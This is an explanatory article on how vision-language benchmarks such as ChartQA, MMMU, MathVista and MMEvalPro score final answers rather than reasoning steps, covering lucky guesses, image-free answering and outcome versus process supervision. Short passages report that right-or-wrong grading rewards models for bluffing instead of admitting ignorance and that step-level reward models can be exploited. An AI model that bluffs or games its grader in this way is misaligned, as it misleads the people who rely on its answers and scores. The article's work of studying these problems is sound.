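# Final answers and verified reasoning steps in vision-language benchmarks

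## What the standard suites contain and how they are scored

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Given a photograph of a bus timetable and the question "When does the last bus leave?", it might reply "23:40". Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An item is one benchmark question with its image and correct answer. For example, an item might pair a bar chart of monthly rainfall in millimetres with the question "How much more rain fell in May than in April?" and the answer "30".

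Many models produce a reasoning trace, the sequence of steps that a model or a person writes between question and answer. For the rainfall item, the trace could be: "The May bar reaches 80. The April bar reaches 50. 80 minus 50 is 30." A perception step states what the image shows, such as "The May bar reaches 80." An inference step derives something from earlier steps, as the subtraction does. Under answer-only scoring, the grader checks only the final answer, so a model that writes out the whole calculation and a model that writes only "30" earn the same point.

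Answer-only scoring is the norm in this field, and four suites from 2022 and 2023 illustrate it. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) was designed to test the questions people really ask about charts, which often need arithmetic and often refer to a colour or a shape. *Learn to Explain* (Lu, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) presents ScienceQA, a set of school questions meant to show whether a system can reason over several steps and explain itself. *MathVista* (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) covers mathematical reasoning about pictures of all kinds, from geometry diagrams to photographs. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses college-level questions to track progress towards AI that matches skilled adults across many fields, though Yue and colleagues cautioned that a high score would be necessary for that but not sufficient.

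| Suite | Questions | Answer format | How a response earns a point | Other material with the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 9,608 human-written, 23,111 machine-generated | Short open answer | Number within 5% of the correct one; otherwise exact match | Data tables for three of the four chart sources |
| ScienceQA | 21,208 | Multiple choice, two to five options | Correct option | Lectures for 83.9%, explanations for 90.5% |
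| MathVista | 6,141 | 55.2% multiple choice; the rest integers, decimals or lists | GPT-4 extracts the answer, which must match the key | Annotations of mixed kinds for 85.6% |
| MMMU | 11,550 | 94.0% multiple choice; the rest open | Text-matching rules extract the answer, which must match the key | Explanations for 17.6% |

### Where the questions come from

ChartQA's charts come from the statistics portal Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers wrote two questions for each chart and answered them. Masry and colleagues asked them for questions that combine at least two operations, such as a sum and a difference, or that refer to visible features such as the height of a bar. In one question, the solver has to find the year in which opinions about Brazil's economy diverged most. This requires reading two lines at every year, subtracting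 each pair of values and finding the largest difference, but the answer key contains only "2015".

People wrote fewer than half of the questions in ChartQA. A language model, T5, generated the rest from written summaries of Statista charts, and ChartQA kept a generated question only if its answer appeared in the chart's data table. Most of those answers are values or labels that one can read straight off the chart. The test set has 1,250 questions of each kind, so a single ChartQA score is the average of the accuracies on the two. The human-written questions are much harder. VisionTaPas, a model introduced in the same paper, answered 29.6% of them correctly, compared with 61.4% of the generated ones.

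The answer key is also slightly unreliable. When a second worker answered the same human-written questions, the two answers matched exactly only 61% of the time. On a sample of 500, agreement rose to 79% when the authors allowed for typos and variants such as "3$" for "3 dollars". They resolved mismatches by hand.

ScienceQA takes its questions from IXL Learning, an online platform for schools, and covers grades 1 to 12 in natural science, social science and language. Fewer than half of the questions (10,332) come with an image, and about a third have neither an image nor a passage of text. The overall score therefore depends largely on questions without images, and only the results on the image questions are relevant to vision.

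To build MathVista, Lu and colleagues took up to 400 items from each of 28 existing datasets and added three new datasets, on puzzle figures, function plots and figures from scientific papers. The 28 include ChartQA and ScienceQA, so MathVista scores are not fully independent of scores on those two suites. Nineteen of the sources were general collections of questions about images, and three annotators voted on which of their questions involved mathematics. The annotators' instructions ruled out questions that need only counting or reading off a number, so an item that passed the vote should require at least one inference step beyond perception.

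For MMMU, about 50 university students collected questions from textbooks, online sources and lecture material in 30 subjects, from art to engineering. Yue and colleagues told them to look for questions whose answers appear in a separate document or at the back of the book, which lowers the chance that a model saw the question and answer together in its training data. The team then removed roughly the easiest tenth of the questions. MMMU aims to measure perception, subject knowledge and reasoning with the same items. A failure in any of the three can lead to a wrong answer, and the score does not distinguish between them.

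### From response to score

All four suites report accuracy, the share of items with a correct final answer. Scoring requires finding the final answer in the model's output and deciding what counts as a match.

ScienceQA is the easiest to score because every question is multiple choice. When a model answers in free text, the grader counts the most similar option as its choice. Slightly more than half of the questions have only two options, and random guessing scores 39.8%.

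ChartQA has open-ended answers. Words must match the key exactly, while a numerical response *p* counts as correct if it is within 5% of the correct value *a*, that is, if |*p* − *a*| ≤ 0.05 × |*a*|. If the key is 200, any answer from 190 to 210 passes. Masry and colleagues took this rule from earlier work on plots, to allow for small errors when software extracts values from a chart image. Slightly wrong perception steps can therefore pass, and the error allowed depends on the size of the answer, not the scale of the chart. Taken literally, the rule would accept any year from 1915 to 2115 for the question about Brazil.

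In MathVista, the prompt specifies what form the answer should take, such as an integer or an option letter. A second model, GPT-4, then extracts the short answer from the full response, and a program converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. In a trial on 200 examples, GPT-4 extracted the answer correctly more than 99.5% of the time, so this step adds little noise. The answers to 5,141 items are private to keep them out of training data. The paper's main results are for the other 1,000 items, a subset named *testmini*.

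MMMU uses hand-written rules with regular expressions, which are patterns that match text, to search each response for a number or a concluding phrase. Yue and colleagues designed the rules to "mitigate the potential influence of any intermediate generations", such as reasoning steps and calculations, so MMMU discards the trace on purpose. If the rules find no valid answer, the program marks an open question wrong but picks an option at random on a multiple-choice question. With four options, that gives the response a one in four chance of full credit.

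The overall MMMU score weights every item equally, so the 2,784 test items in technology and engineering together count almost three times as much as the 947 in the humanities and social sciences. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 41.7% on technology and engineering and 76.3% on the humanities and social sciences, so the mix of subjects considerably affects the overall score.

Such rules are attractive because two laboratories that apply them to the same responses will get the same score, or nearly the same in MMMU's case, and they don't have to agree on what a good explanation looks like.

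### Lectures, explanations and data tables

These suites contain more than inputs and outputs. ScienceQA in particular also supplies lectures and explanations. For an item about a baby's hand opening a cabinet door, the lecture gives the general background that a force is a push or a pull. The explanation then reasons that the hand's force on the door is a pull because the door opens towards the hand. The lectures are generic, and 261 of them cover 17,798 questions. Each explanation is specific to its question, and the average length is about 48 words.

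Lu and colleagues used the dataset's lectures and explanations to train and prompt models, and they assessed the models' own explanations separately from the accuracy score. Human raters judged whether each explanation was relevant, correct and complete. GPT-3, a text model that received a caption in place of each image, reached 75.2% accuracy, and 65.2% of its explanations met all three criteria. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on the dataset, wrote text that overlapped far more with the supplied lectures and explanations, but only 56.9% of its explanations met all three criteria. Overlap with a reference text was evidently a poor guide to quality here, perhaps because UnifiedQA had learned the style of the reference more than its substance.

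The raters judged each explanation as a whole rather than sentence by sentence, so this exercise did not check individual reasoning steps. The models also wrote the answer before the lecture and explanation, so the text justified an answer already given. When the authors reversed the order on 1,000 test questions, GPT-3's accuracy fell from 73.6% to between 51.5% and 60.6%, depending on the arrangement. They attributed the drop mainly to long explanations that stopped early or used up the permitted length before the model reached an answer.

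MathVista inherited its extra annotations from its source datasets, and the paper lists their lack of a common format as a limitation. An item from one geometry dataset comes with a logical formula describing the problem, an item about a table comes with a prose solution, and an item from a collection of university-level problems comes with the name of a theorem. Each could help someone check a solution, but no single procedure could run over all of them. To assess the explanations given by Bard, Google's chatbot, Lu and colleagues paid people to read 250 of its responses.

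MMMU includes written explanations for 2,035 of its 11,550 questions. Expert annotators used these explanations, where available, to identify the root causes of 150 wrong answers by GPT-4V. They attributed 35% of the errors to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to reasoning. Most of the rest were misread questions, refusals and a few faulty items. An accuracy score cannot provide this breakdown, which required subject knowledge to produce. The sample included only wrong answers, so the analysis does not cover how GPT-4V reached its correct ones.

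ChartQA supplies no worked solutions, but it includes the data table behind each chart for every source except Pew. One could use these tables to check a perception step such as "the May bar reaches 80" directly. Masry and colleagues instead used them as input to their models. VisionTaPas scored 61.8% when given the true table and 45.5% when software had to extract the data from the image. The 16-point gap roughly measures how much misread charts lowered this model's score, but because it is a difference between two totals, it doesn't show which step failed on a given item.

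The headline scores of the four suites depend only on final answers. None of the suites provides, for all of its items, a solution split into steps that could each be marked right or wrong.

### Launch scores, successors and current results

The launch scores are now out of date, but they help explain why researchers adopted the suites, since the best models had plenty of room to improve on every one. On ChartQA, the top result without the true data table was 51.8%. On ScienceQA, GPT-3 scored 75.2% and human workers scored 88.4%. GPT-4V was the best model on MathVista with 49.9%, while humans scored 60.3%. On MMMU, GPT-4V scored 55.7% and Google's Gemini Ultra scored 59%, while human experts scored between 76.2% and 88.6% on the smaller validation set.

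These human figures are not comparable. MathVista's came from online workers with at least a high school diploma, who had 20 minutes to answer five questions. MMMU's came from 90 final-year college students, who answered questions in their own subjects with their textbooks open. A model that exceeds "human performance" on MathVista has therefore met a much lower standard than one that does so on MMMU.

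By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had already reached 69.1% on MMMU's validation set. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng et al., 2024) introduced a harder version that year. It removed questions that text-only models could answer, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and added a second copy of each of the 1,730 remaining questions as a screenshot or photograph containing the question. GPT-4o scored 54.0% with the longer lists of options and 49.7% on the pictures.

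GPT-4o had scored 64.7% on the filtered questions with the original four options, so its score fell by 10.7 points with the longer lists. Random guessing accounts for only part of this drop, since a model that could answer some questions and picked at random on the rest would have lost about six points. Presumably the new options also led the model into errors, or made it harder to reach the answer by eliminating implausible choices.

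Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), who built the benchmark CharXiv, similarly revised 174 chart items from MathVista, some of them originally from ChartQA, by keeping the charts and writing new questions about them. The score of SPHINX V2, a model with publicly available weights, dropped from 63.2% to 28.7%, while the proprietary models in the comparison held roughly steady. Wang and colleagues suspect that the weaker models had trained on data too similar to the test. Whatever the cause, the drop shows that a good score on one set of chart questions does not guarantee a good score on another set about the same charts.

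CharXiv consists of 2,323 charts from scientific papers. Each has one reasoning question and four descriptive questions about features such as axis labels and the number of lines. GPT-4o answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions and 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly, while people scored 92.1% and 80.5%. CharXiv comes closer than the other suites described here to scoring perception and inference separately, but only by asking different questions for each. GPT-4o also serves as the grader. It extracts the final answer to each question and marks it right or wrong, so an axis misread partway through a reasoning question is not scored separately.

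Coverage of recent model releases mainly mentions these successors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 88.7% on CharXiv's reasoning questions in December 2025, above the human score in the original paper. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, outscored all other models on MMMU-Pro, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The website Agentpedia lists CharXiv's reasoning questions among the tests on which Anthropic reported strong results for Claude Mythos 5. For that model's sibling, Claude Fable 5, it gives scores of 57.9% on OfficeQA Pro and 29.8% on GDP.pdf, two tests with professional documents that still leave much room for improvement.

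Developers now also emphasize other kinds of tests. The Next Web (2026) highlighted figures from OpenAI's September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra, including 99.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Research papers still use the older suites. For example, *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes a way for models to reason with editable drawings, uses MathVista, with accuracy as the main measure.

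The format has stayed the same as the questions have become harder. *ChartQAPro* (2025) added conversational, hypothetical and fact-checking questions about charts, again as question-answer pairs. *ChartMuseum* (2025) consists of 1,162 sets of an image, a question and a short answer. It leaves out questions that only ask what a chart visibly shows, on the grounds that every reasoning question already requires that kind of reading. This is a reasonable way to save effort if a model that answers correctly must have read the chart correctly.

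## What a final answer implies about the steps behind it

ChartMuseum's shortcut assumes that a correct answer requires a correct reading of the chart, but this assumption can fail. Suppose a chart has three bars, at 34, 27 and 22, and an item asks for the difference between the highest and the lowest, which is 12. A model that reads 34 and 22 and subtracts is marked correct. So is a model that reads both bars two units too high, as 36 and 24, and a model that ignores the chart and happens to guess 12. Only the first model's trace is sound, meaning that every step is correct and the answer follows from the steps.

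An answer of 12 doesn't determine the two readings behind it, because any two readings that are 12 apart give the same answer. ChartQA's 5% tolerance doesn't cause this ambiguity, since 12 is exactly right. The middle bar hardly affects the answer, so a model could read it as 30 and still be marked correct.

A wrong answer is a little more informative than a right one, because if the key is correct and the answer came from the trace, at least one step must be faulty. But the answer alone may not show which step. Suppose a question asks for the difference between a chart's highest bar, 34, and its lowest, 22. An answer of 13 could come from reading the highest bar as 35, reading the lowest as 21, or subtracting incorrectly. Someone has to read the trace to find out. In *DynaMath*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2024) read the traces for 169 mathematics questions that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet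 got wrong. They attributed 33.1% of the failures to misread figures, 26.6% to reasoning, 18.9% to calculation and 17.8% to invented information.

### How much of a score could be luck

Let *A* be a model's accuracy, *s* the share of items that it solves soundly, and *g* its success rate on the remaining items. Then

*A* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*, and therefore *s* = (*A* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

A benchmark reports *A*. For an accuracy of 0.70, the other quantities could be any of these:

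| Success rate without a sound solution (*g*) | Share of items with a sound solution (*s*) | Share of correct answers that are sound (*s*/*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 57% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 36% |

A *g* of 0.25 corresponds to blind guessing among four options. It could well be higher, because a model can rule out implausible options, make errors that cancel, or pick up clues from the wording. Some models score well above chance on visual questions without the images. If *g* is unknown, a score of 70% is compatible with any *s* from 0 to 0.70.

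The formula depends on a sound solution always earning the point. A sound solution can lose the point if the answer key is wrong or the grading program extracts the wrong part of the response, so *s* could even exceed *A*. The formula also requires sorting solutions into sound and unsound, and people may disagree about a harmless slip such as misreading the middle bar. The rate *g* is an average, so the rate for individual items can vary, and *g* may well differ between models.

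Long solutions leave more room for unsound steps. If a solution has ten steps and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599). For 90% of such solutions to be faultless, each step would need to be right about 99% of the time. These figures are illustrative. Real errors probably cluster on hard items, which would leave more solutions free of errors at the same step accuracy.

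### The case for scoring only the answer

Comparing an answer with a key is easy to reproduce and takes almost no work. It also doesn't favor one method over another. On the three-bar chart, a solver could count the gridlines between the tops of the two bars and arrive at 12 without ever stating a height. A grader who looked for "34" and "22" would mark down this good solution. Answer-only scoring also works for models that write no trace.

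Checking steps introduces errors of its own. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MMEvalPro*, objected that human grading of reasoning is laborious and hard to reproduce. Grading by a proprietary model costs money, and the results can change when the developer updates the model. Developers face the same choice in training, where they can reward a model for its answers or for its steps. *VeriGate* (2026) describes answer-based rewards as reliable and hard to game if the checker is trustworthy. Process reward models, which learn to judge individual steps, can be biased and easier to exploit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls answer-based rewards cheap and scalable, though they do not show which step caused a success or a failure. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, write that grading only the answers in a benchmark is easy to scale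 up and suits any kind of task, but gives a correct answer reached by luck the same credit as a well-reasoned solution.

Luck may not matter much for ranking models. On 1,000 items, the standard error of a 70% score is about 1.4 percentage points, so random luck will rarely reverse the order of two models that are truly five points apart. If all models have the same *g*, ranking them by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by how many items they solve soundly, although the gaps between them shrink by a factor of 1 − *g*.

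Adding more items does not remove differences in *g*, however. A model with *s* = 0.25 and *g* = 0.6 scores 70%, while one with *s* = 0.53 and *g* = 0.25 scores only about 65%, even though it soundly solves more than twice as many items. Such differences seem likely in practice, since Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger language models are also better guessers. They found that larger models in one family did better on visual questions without seeing the images. Answer-only rankings are therefore most reliable between models that get lucky answers at similar rates, but this cannot be determined from the scores alone.

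### Making guesses less profitable

Adding answer options reduces the credit a model gets for lucky guesses while keeping answer-only scoring. A model that solves 60% of items soundly and guesses blindly on the rest scores 70% on average with four options and 64% with ten. MMMU-Pro made this change, and open-ended questions reduce lucky guesses further. Neither approach helps with cases like 36 minus 24, where the model reaches the right answer through unsound steps rather than by guessing.

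Another way is to penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) showed that right-or-wrong grading always favours guessing over admitting ignorance, because "I don't know" earns zero while an answer with any chance of being right earns more than zero on average. In the example with 60% sound solutions, a model that abstains on everything else scores 60%, and an equally capable model that guesses among four options scores 70%.

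Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks, most of them for text, and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for abstaining. MMMU's grading program can even pick an answer at random for the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that optimizing models for such tests leads them to bluff, and that this helps explain why confident falsehoods persist after training. Their argument is based on incentives and does not measure how much bluffing would decline under other scoring rules.

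Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9.

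This rule discourages low-confidence answers. A model that misreads both bars with high confidence will still answer 12 and get the point. A correct guess also earns as much as a sound solution, so the rule changes how often models guess but doesn't show which correct answers were guesses.

### Asking about the steps separately

Huang and colleagues kept the multiple-choice format but grouped the questions in threes. They took questions from MMMU, ScienceQA and MathVista, and annotators wrote two more for each: a perception question about the image and a knowledge question about a fact or rule needed for the solution. Their benchmark, MMEvalPro, contains 2,138 of these triplets. Its main measure, genuine accuracy, gives credit only when a model answers all three correctly. Random guessing scores 31.3% on the original questions and 2.5% on this measure.

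GPT-4o averaged 64.7% on the original questions but only 30.1% in genuine accuracy. The corresponding figures for graduate students were 72.7% and 62.9%. Text-only models averaged no more than 8.1% in genuine accuracy. In one geometry item, GPT-4o found the correct angle by citing a formula, but it then failed to select the same formula in the knowledge question and miscounted the figure's triangles in the perception question.

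Part of this drop is unsurprising, because a model that answers three questions has three chances to make a mistake. A better test is whether a correct original answer makes a correct perception answer more likely. On the triplets from MMMU, the students answered 80.7% of all perception questions correctly, and 93.6% of those whose original question they had got right. GPT-4o's figures were 63.1% and 63.3%. On the MathVista triplets, GPT-4o did slightly worse on perception questions when its original answer was correct (53.6%) than overall (57.3%). Its correct answers were therefore almost no help in predicting whether it could answer a basic question about the same image.

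The linked questions are also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. A correct answer to a perception question shows that the model can read the image when asked, but it may not have done so when it solved the original item. Multiple choice can also hide a misreading. If a question about the highest bar offers 14, 24, 34 and 44, a model that misreads the bar as 36 will still choose the correct answer, 34. A model can also fail a linked question about something its own method did not require. The approach is laborious too, because people had to write two new questions for every original one.

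### Changing the numbers

Zou and colleagues tested whether models that answer a question correctly can still do so when the question changes. Their benchmark, DynaMath, consists of 501 seed questions, each written as a Python program that can generate new versions with their answers. Most of the programs also draw a new figure each time. The researchers generated ten variants of each seed and computed two scores. Average-case accuracy is the share of all 5,010 variants that a model answers correctly. Worst-case accuracy is the share of seeds for which it answers all ten variants correctly. A model is unlikely to get all ten right by luck. Even with a 60% chance of success on each variant, it would do so only 0.6% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

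| Model | Average-case accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 35.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.5% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 55.1% | 28.3% |

Randomness in the models' output explains only a small part of the gap. When Zou and colleagues repeated questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer 94.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL-72B 98.9%. On 21.8% of the seed questions, GPT-4o could solve some variants but consistently failed on others.

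One of these seeds shows the graph of *f*(*x*) = |*x* − *a*| and asks whether the function is differentiable at *x* = 0. The graph has a sharp corner at *x* = *a*, so the function is differentiable at 0 unless *a* is 0. GPT-4o tended to place the corner at 0 regardless of where it was, and it gave wrong answers to seven of eight further variants with a shifted graph. Placing the corner at 0 gives the right answer for the unshifted graph, so a benchmark that contained only that version would have given GPT-4o full credit.

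Worst-case accuracy can also be too strict. A model with a sound method that makes mistakes on 5% of variants would pass all ten only about 60% of the time. The drop is also harder to interpret because there is no worst-case score for people, only the students' average of 77.3% on two variants of each seed. Still, the results show some reliability. If GPT-4o had had the same independent 64% chance of answering each variant correctly, it would have passed all ten for about 1% of the seeds, but it did so for 34.7%.

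Some errors go undetected no matter how the numbers in a question change. A model that always reads bars two units too high would answer all ten variants of the three-bar question correctly, because the excess cancels every time.

### What the theory of learning adds

There is a closely related debate in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Outcome supervision gives one reward for a whole sequence of steps, while process supervision gives a reward for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome supervision is only modestly harder to learn from. Researchers had commonly assumed that it was fundamentally harder.

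In their main setting, the learner has a fixed dataset of *n* sequences, each with *H* steps. Every step has a true reward, but the dataset records only each sequence's total. The true reward function must be among the candidates the learner considers. The data must also cover the situations that matter. The coefficient *C* measures this coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the behaviour under evaluation takes an action in a situation to how often the behaviour that produced the data did so.

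The learner chooses the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals. Its error in estimating the value of a behaviour is then at most *H*^(3/2) × √(*C*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The amount of data it needs grows polynomially with the number of steps, but could grow exponentially with earlier approaches.

This is surprising because errors in the estimated step rewards can cancel within a sequence, as the two misreadings do on the chart. The proof relies on different sequences passing through the same situation. If the errors before that point varied a lot, the errors after it could not cancel all of them, and some totals would be wrong. A benchmark could use a similar idea by asking several questions about each chart. A model that reads the bars as 36 and 24 gets their difference right but would give their sum as 60 instead of 56, which is outside even ChartQA's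 tolerance.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later quantified how much more data outcome supervision can require. In the worst case, whatever algorithm is used, a learner given only the total reward for each sequence needs roughly *H* times as many sequences as one given the reward for every step, where *H* is the number of steps in a sequence.

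They also found that outcome supervision can fail badly when a sequence earns a reward only if every step succeeds. A learner may then need a number of sequences that grows like 2^*H*, because, as with a combination lock, a failed attempt does not reveal which part was wrong. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that collect their own data and also got mixed results. Outcomes suffice for efficient learning in a broad class of problems. But in one two-step problem that is easy with step rewards, learning from outcomes alone requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions of the reward function.

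These conditions fit reasoning traces poorly. A trace is sound only if every step is right, so soundness is closer to the combination lock than to a sum of rewards. Coverage is also a problem. Jia and colleagues point out that when a language model generates text token by token, each situation includes everything written so far. Two traces that have diverged never reach the same situation again, so the coverage requirement becomes about as demanding as the one the theorem was meant to avoid.

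*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains more directly when training on outcomes teaches a model about steps. The model's written reasoning must carry information about whether the steps are correct if the model rarely gets the outcome wrong, the input alone does not reveal the outcome, and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right. The second condition fails when answers can be guessed from the question, and errors that cancel out weaken the third.

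Even where the theorems apply, they concern learning rather than measurement. They guarantee that a learner with enough data can find behaviour that earns high rewards, but not that any particular trace is correct. The learner has more information than an answer-only grader, because its dataset includes all the steps and lacks only their individual rewards, while the grader ignores the steps. The two tasks also differ in what counts as an error. Reading every bar two units too high does no harm to a learner that only needs the differences between bars, but it matters to someone who needs the height of a bar.

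## Tests that take the image away

A model can answer some questions without the image because the wording, the answer options or general knowledge point to the answer. Researchers find such questions by running a benchmark twice, once with the images and once without. The score in the second run is called the no-image accuracy. The model has no image to perceive in that run, so none of its perception steps can be sound, and its correct answers must come from the text, general knowledge or luck.

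### Moving information from the text to the diagram

Many visual mathematics questions repeat in words what the diagram already shows. *MathVerse* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2024) deleted the repeated text from 120 such questions. Most of the models tested became much less accurate, and some scored lower with the diagram and shortened text than with the full text alone.

MathVerse contains 2,612 problems on geometry and functions, and annotators produced six versions of each. They distinguished three kinds of text: descriptions of what is plainly visible (such as which shapes the figure contains), properties that take a closer look (two lines are parallel), and measurements that the solver needs (an angle is 45 degrees). The text-dominant version includes all three and the diagram, and the text-lite version leaves out the descriptions. Other versions remove more text or write the measurements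 into the diagram, and the vision-only version presents the entire question as a picture. The text-only version keeps all the text and drops the diagram. The table gives the accuracy of final answers on a subset of 788 problems.

| Solver | Text-dominant | Text-lite | Text-only | Vision-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College students | 71.2% | 70.9% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4V | 54.7% | 41.4% | 48.7% | 31.6% |
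| Qwen-VL-Max | 30.7% | 26.1% | 28.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4, without images | 46.5% | 20.7% | 46.5% | – |

The students' scores barely changed when the descriptions were removed, but fell 29.5 points without the diagram. GPT-4V lost 13.3 points without the descriptions and only 6.0 without the diagram, so it was getting more information from the text than from the diagram.

The paper's abstract also reports that some models, naming Qwen-VL-Max and InternLM-XComposer2, were over 5% more accurate without the diagram. Those gains are in a combined score, and GPT-4V's scores for individual steps make up 70% of it. On final answers alone, removing the diagram lowered Qwen-VL-Max's score by 1.8 points and InternLM-XComposer2's by 5.8.

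### Filtering out questions that need no image

Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU questions for MMMU-Pro by testing whether models could answer them without the image. Four text-only models answered every question ten times, and had to give an answer even when their output stated that the image was needed. The team excluded a question if at least three of the four models each answered it correctly more than five times, then sampled 60 of the remaining questions in each of 30 subjects.

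One of the original questions asks for the five stages of a bacteriophage infection, which are labelled A to E in a figure. Only one option lists the stages in their biological order. Llama 3 70B wrote that it could not see the image and picked that option, which was correct.

The filter let through questions that two of the four models could answer, and text-only models still got some of the others right from hints in the options. Experts working with GPT-4o therefore wrote more options, which lowered the score for random guessing from 24.9% to 12.8%. The experts also dropped 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images. A model has to read MMMU-Pro's screenshots and photographs to find the question, but it may still be able to answer from the transcribed text alone.

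Benchmark builders still filter this way, with varying strictness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) removes or rewrites questions whose answers follow from the wording or from common expectations. *MemLens* (2026), a test of long-term memory, instructs a text-only judge to reject a question only if the text explicitly contains the answer, so a question whose answer can be guessed from the text would pass.

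### No-image scores of frontier models

MMMU-Pro's filter relied on text-only models from 2024, and later models can do more with the same text. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks with and without images. Three were general (MMMU-Pro and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). For each pair of model and benchmark, they computed

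mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%.

Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The average for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top. Asadi and colleagues also write that, for every pair of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added, which means a mirage score above 50%.

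Counts elsewhere in the paper do not quite fit that last claim. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. Different prompts might explain the discrepancy, since mentioning the benchmark's name raised this model's no-image accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The researchers take this effect of the name as a sign that models have learned the patterns of particular datasets from public training sets and leaked test questions.

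The models also received the same prompts as in the runs with images, so they were instructed to answer from an image that was not there. On the three benchmarks with image-based multiple-choice questions, the prompts also required them to select exactly one answer. These instructions left little room for caution, and a model could have noticed that the image was missing and guessed anyway. The high scores are therefore better evidence about the questions than about whether the models noticed the missing image.

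To test how much a dataset's text reveals about the answers, the team trained a "super-guesser" from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters. Its training data was 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, it outperformed the frontier vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model predates ReXVQA by about nine months, so it had probably not seen the test questions.

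A score above the radiologists' on ReXVQA is therefore no evidence that a model can read X-rays. The super-guesser, a text model, had studied 100,000 questions from the same source, and it could not help a patient whose X-ray came without answer options.

### How much of the score is chance

A mirage score includes lucky guesses from the runs with and without images. VQA-RAD's 430 test questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. If a model scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them, its mirage score would still be about 71%.

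Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this by subtracting the accuracy expected from chance, *c*, from both scores:

share kept above chance = (accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

For a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the uncorrected ratios on the benchmark BLINK and on MathVerse's multiple-choice questions were almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.85, but after the correction they were 0.27 and 0.66. The model evidently needed the images far more on BLINK than on the MathVerse questions.

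The same correction works on the counts in *Mirage*, with *c* set to 25% for MMMU-Pro (the study used the four-option version) and 20% for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
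| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The corrected shares are considerably lower but still far from zero. Ye and colleagues also found that another model, Gemma-3, kept about three quarters of its accuracy without images on free-form questions from a common training set. Chance can't explain this result, because random guesses rarely succeed on such questions.

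Newer tests can keep accuracy very low when the image is removed. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, reran the strongest model it tested, GPT-6 Astra, on all 522 tasks without the images or videos. The score dropped from 53.6% to 6.6%. In this rerun, the model passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts but only four tasks every time, which looks like lucky guessing on questions with two plausible answers.

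### Telling the model that the image is missing

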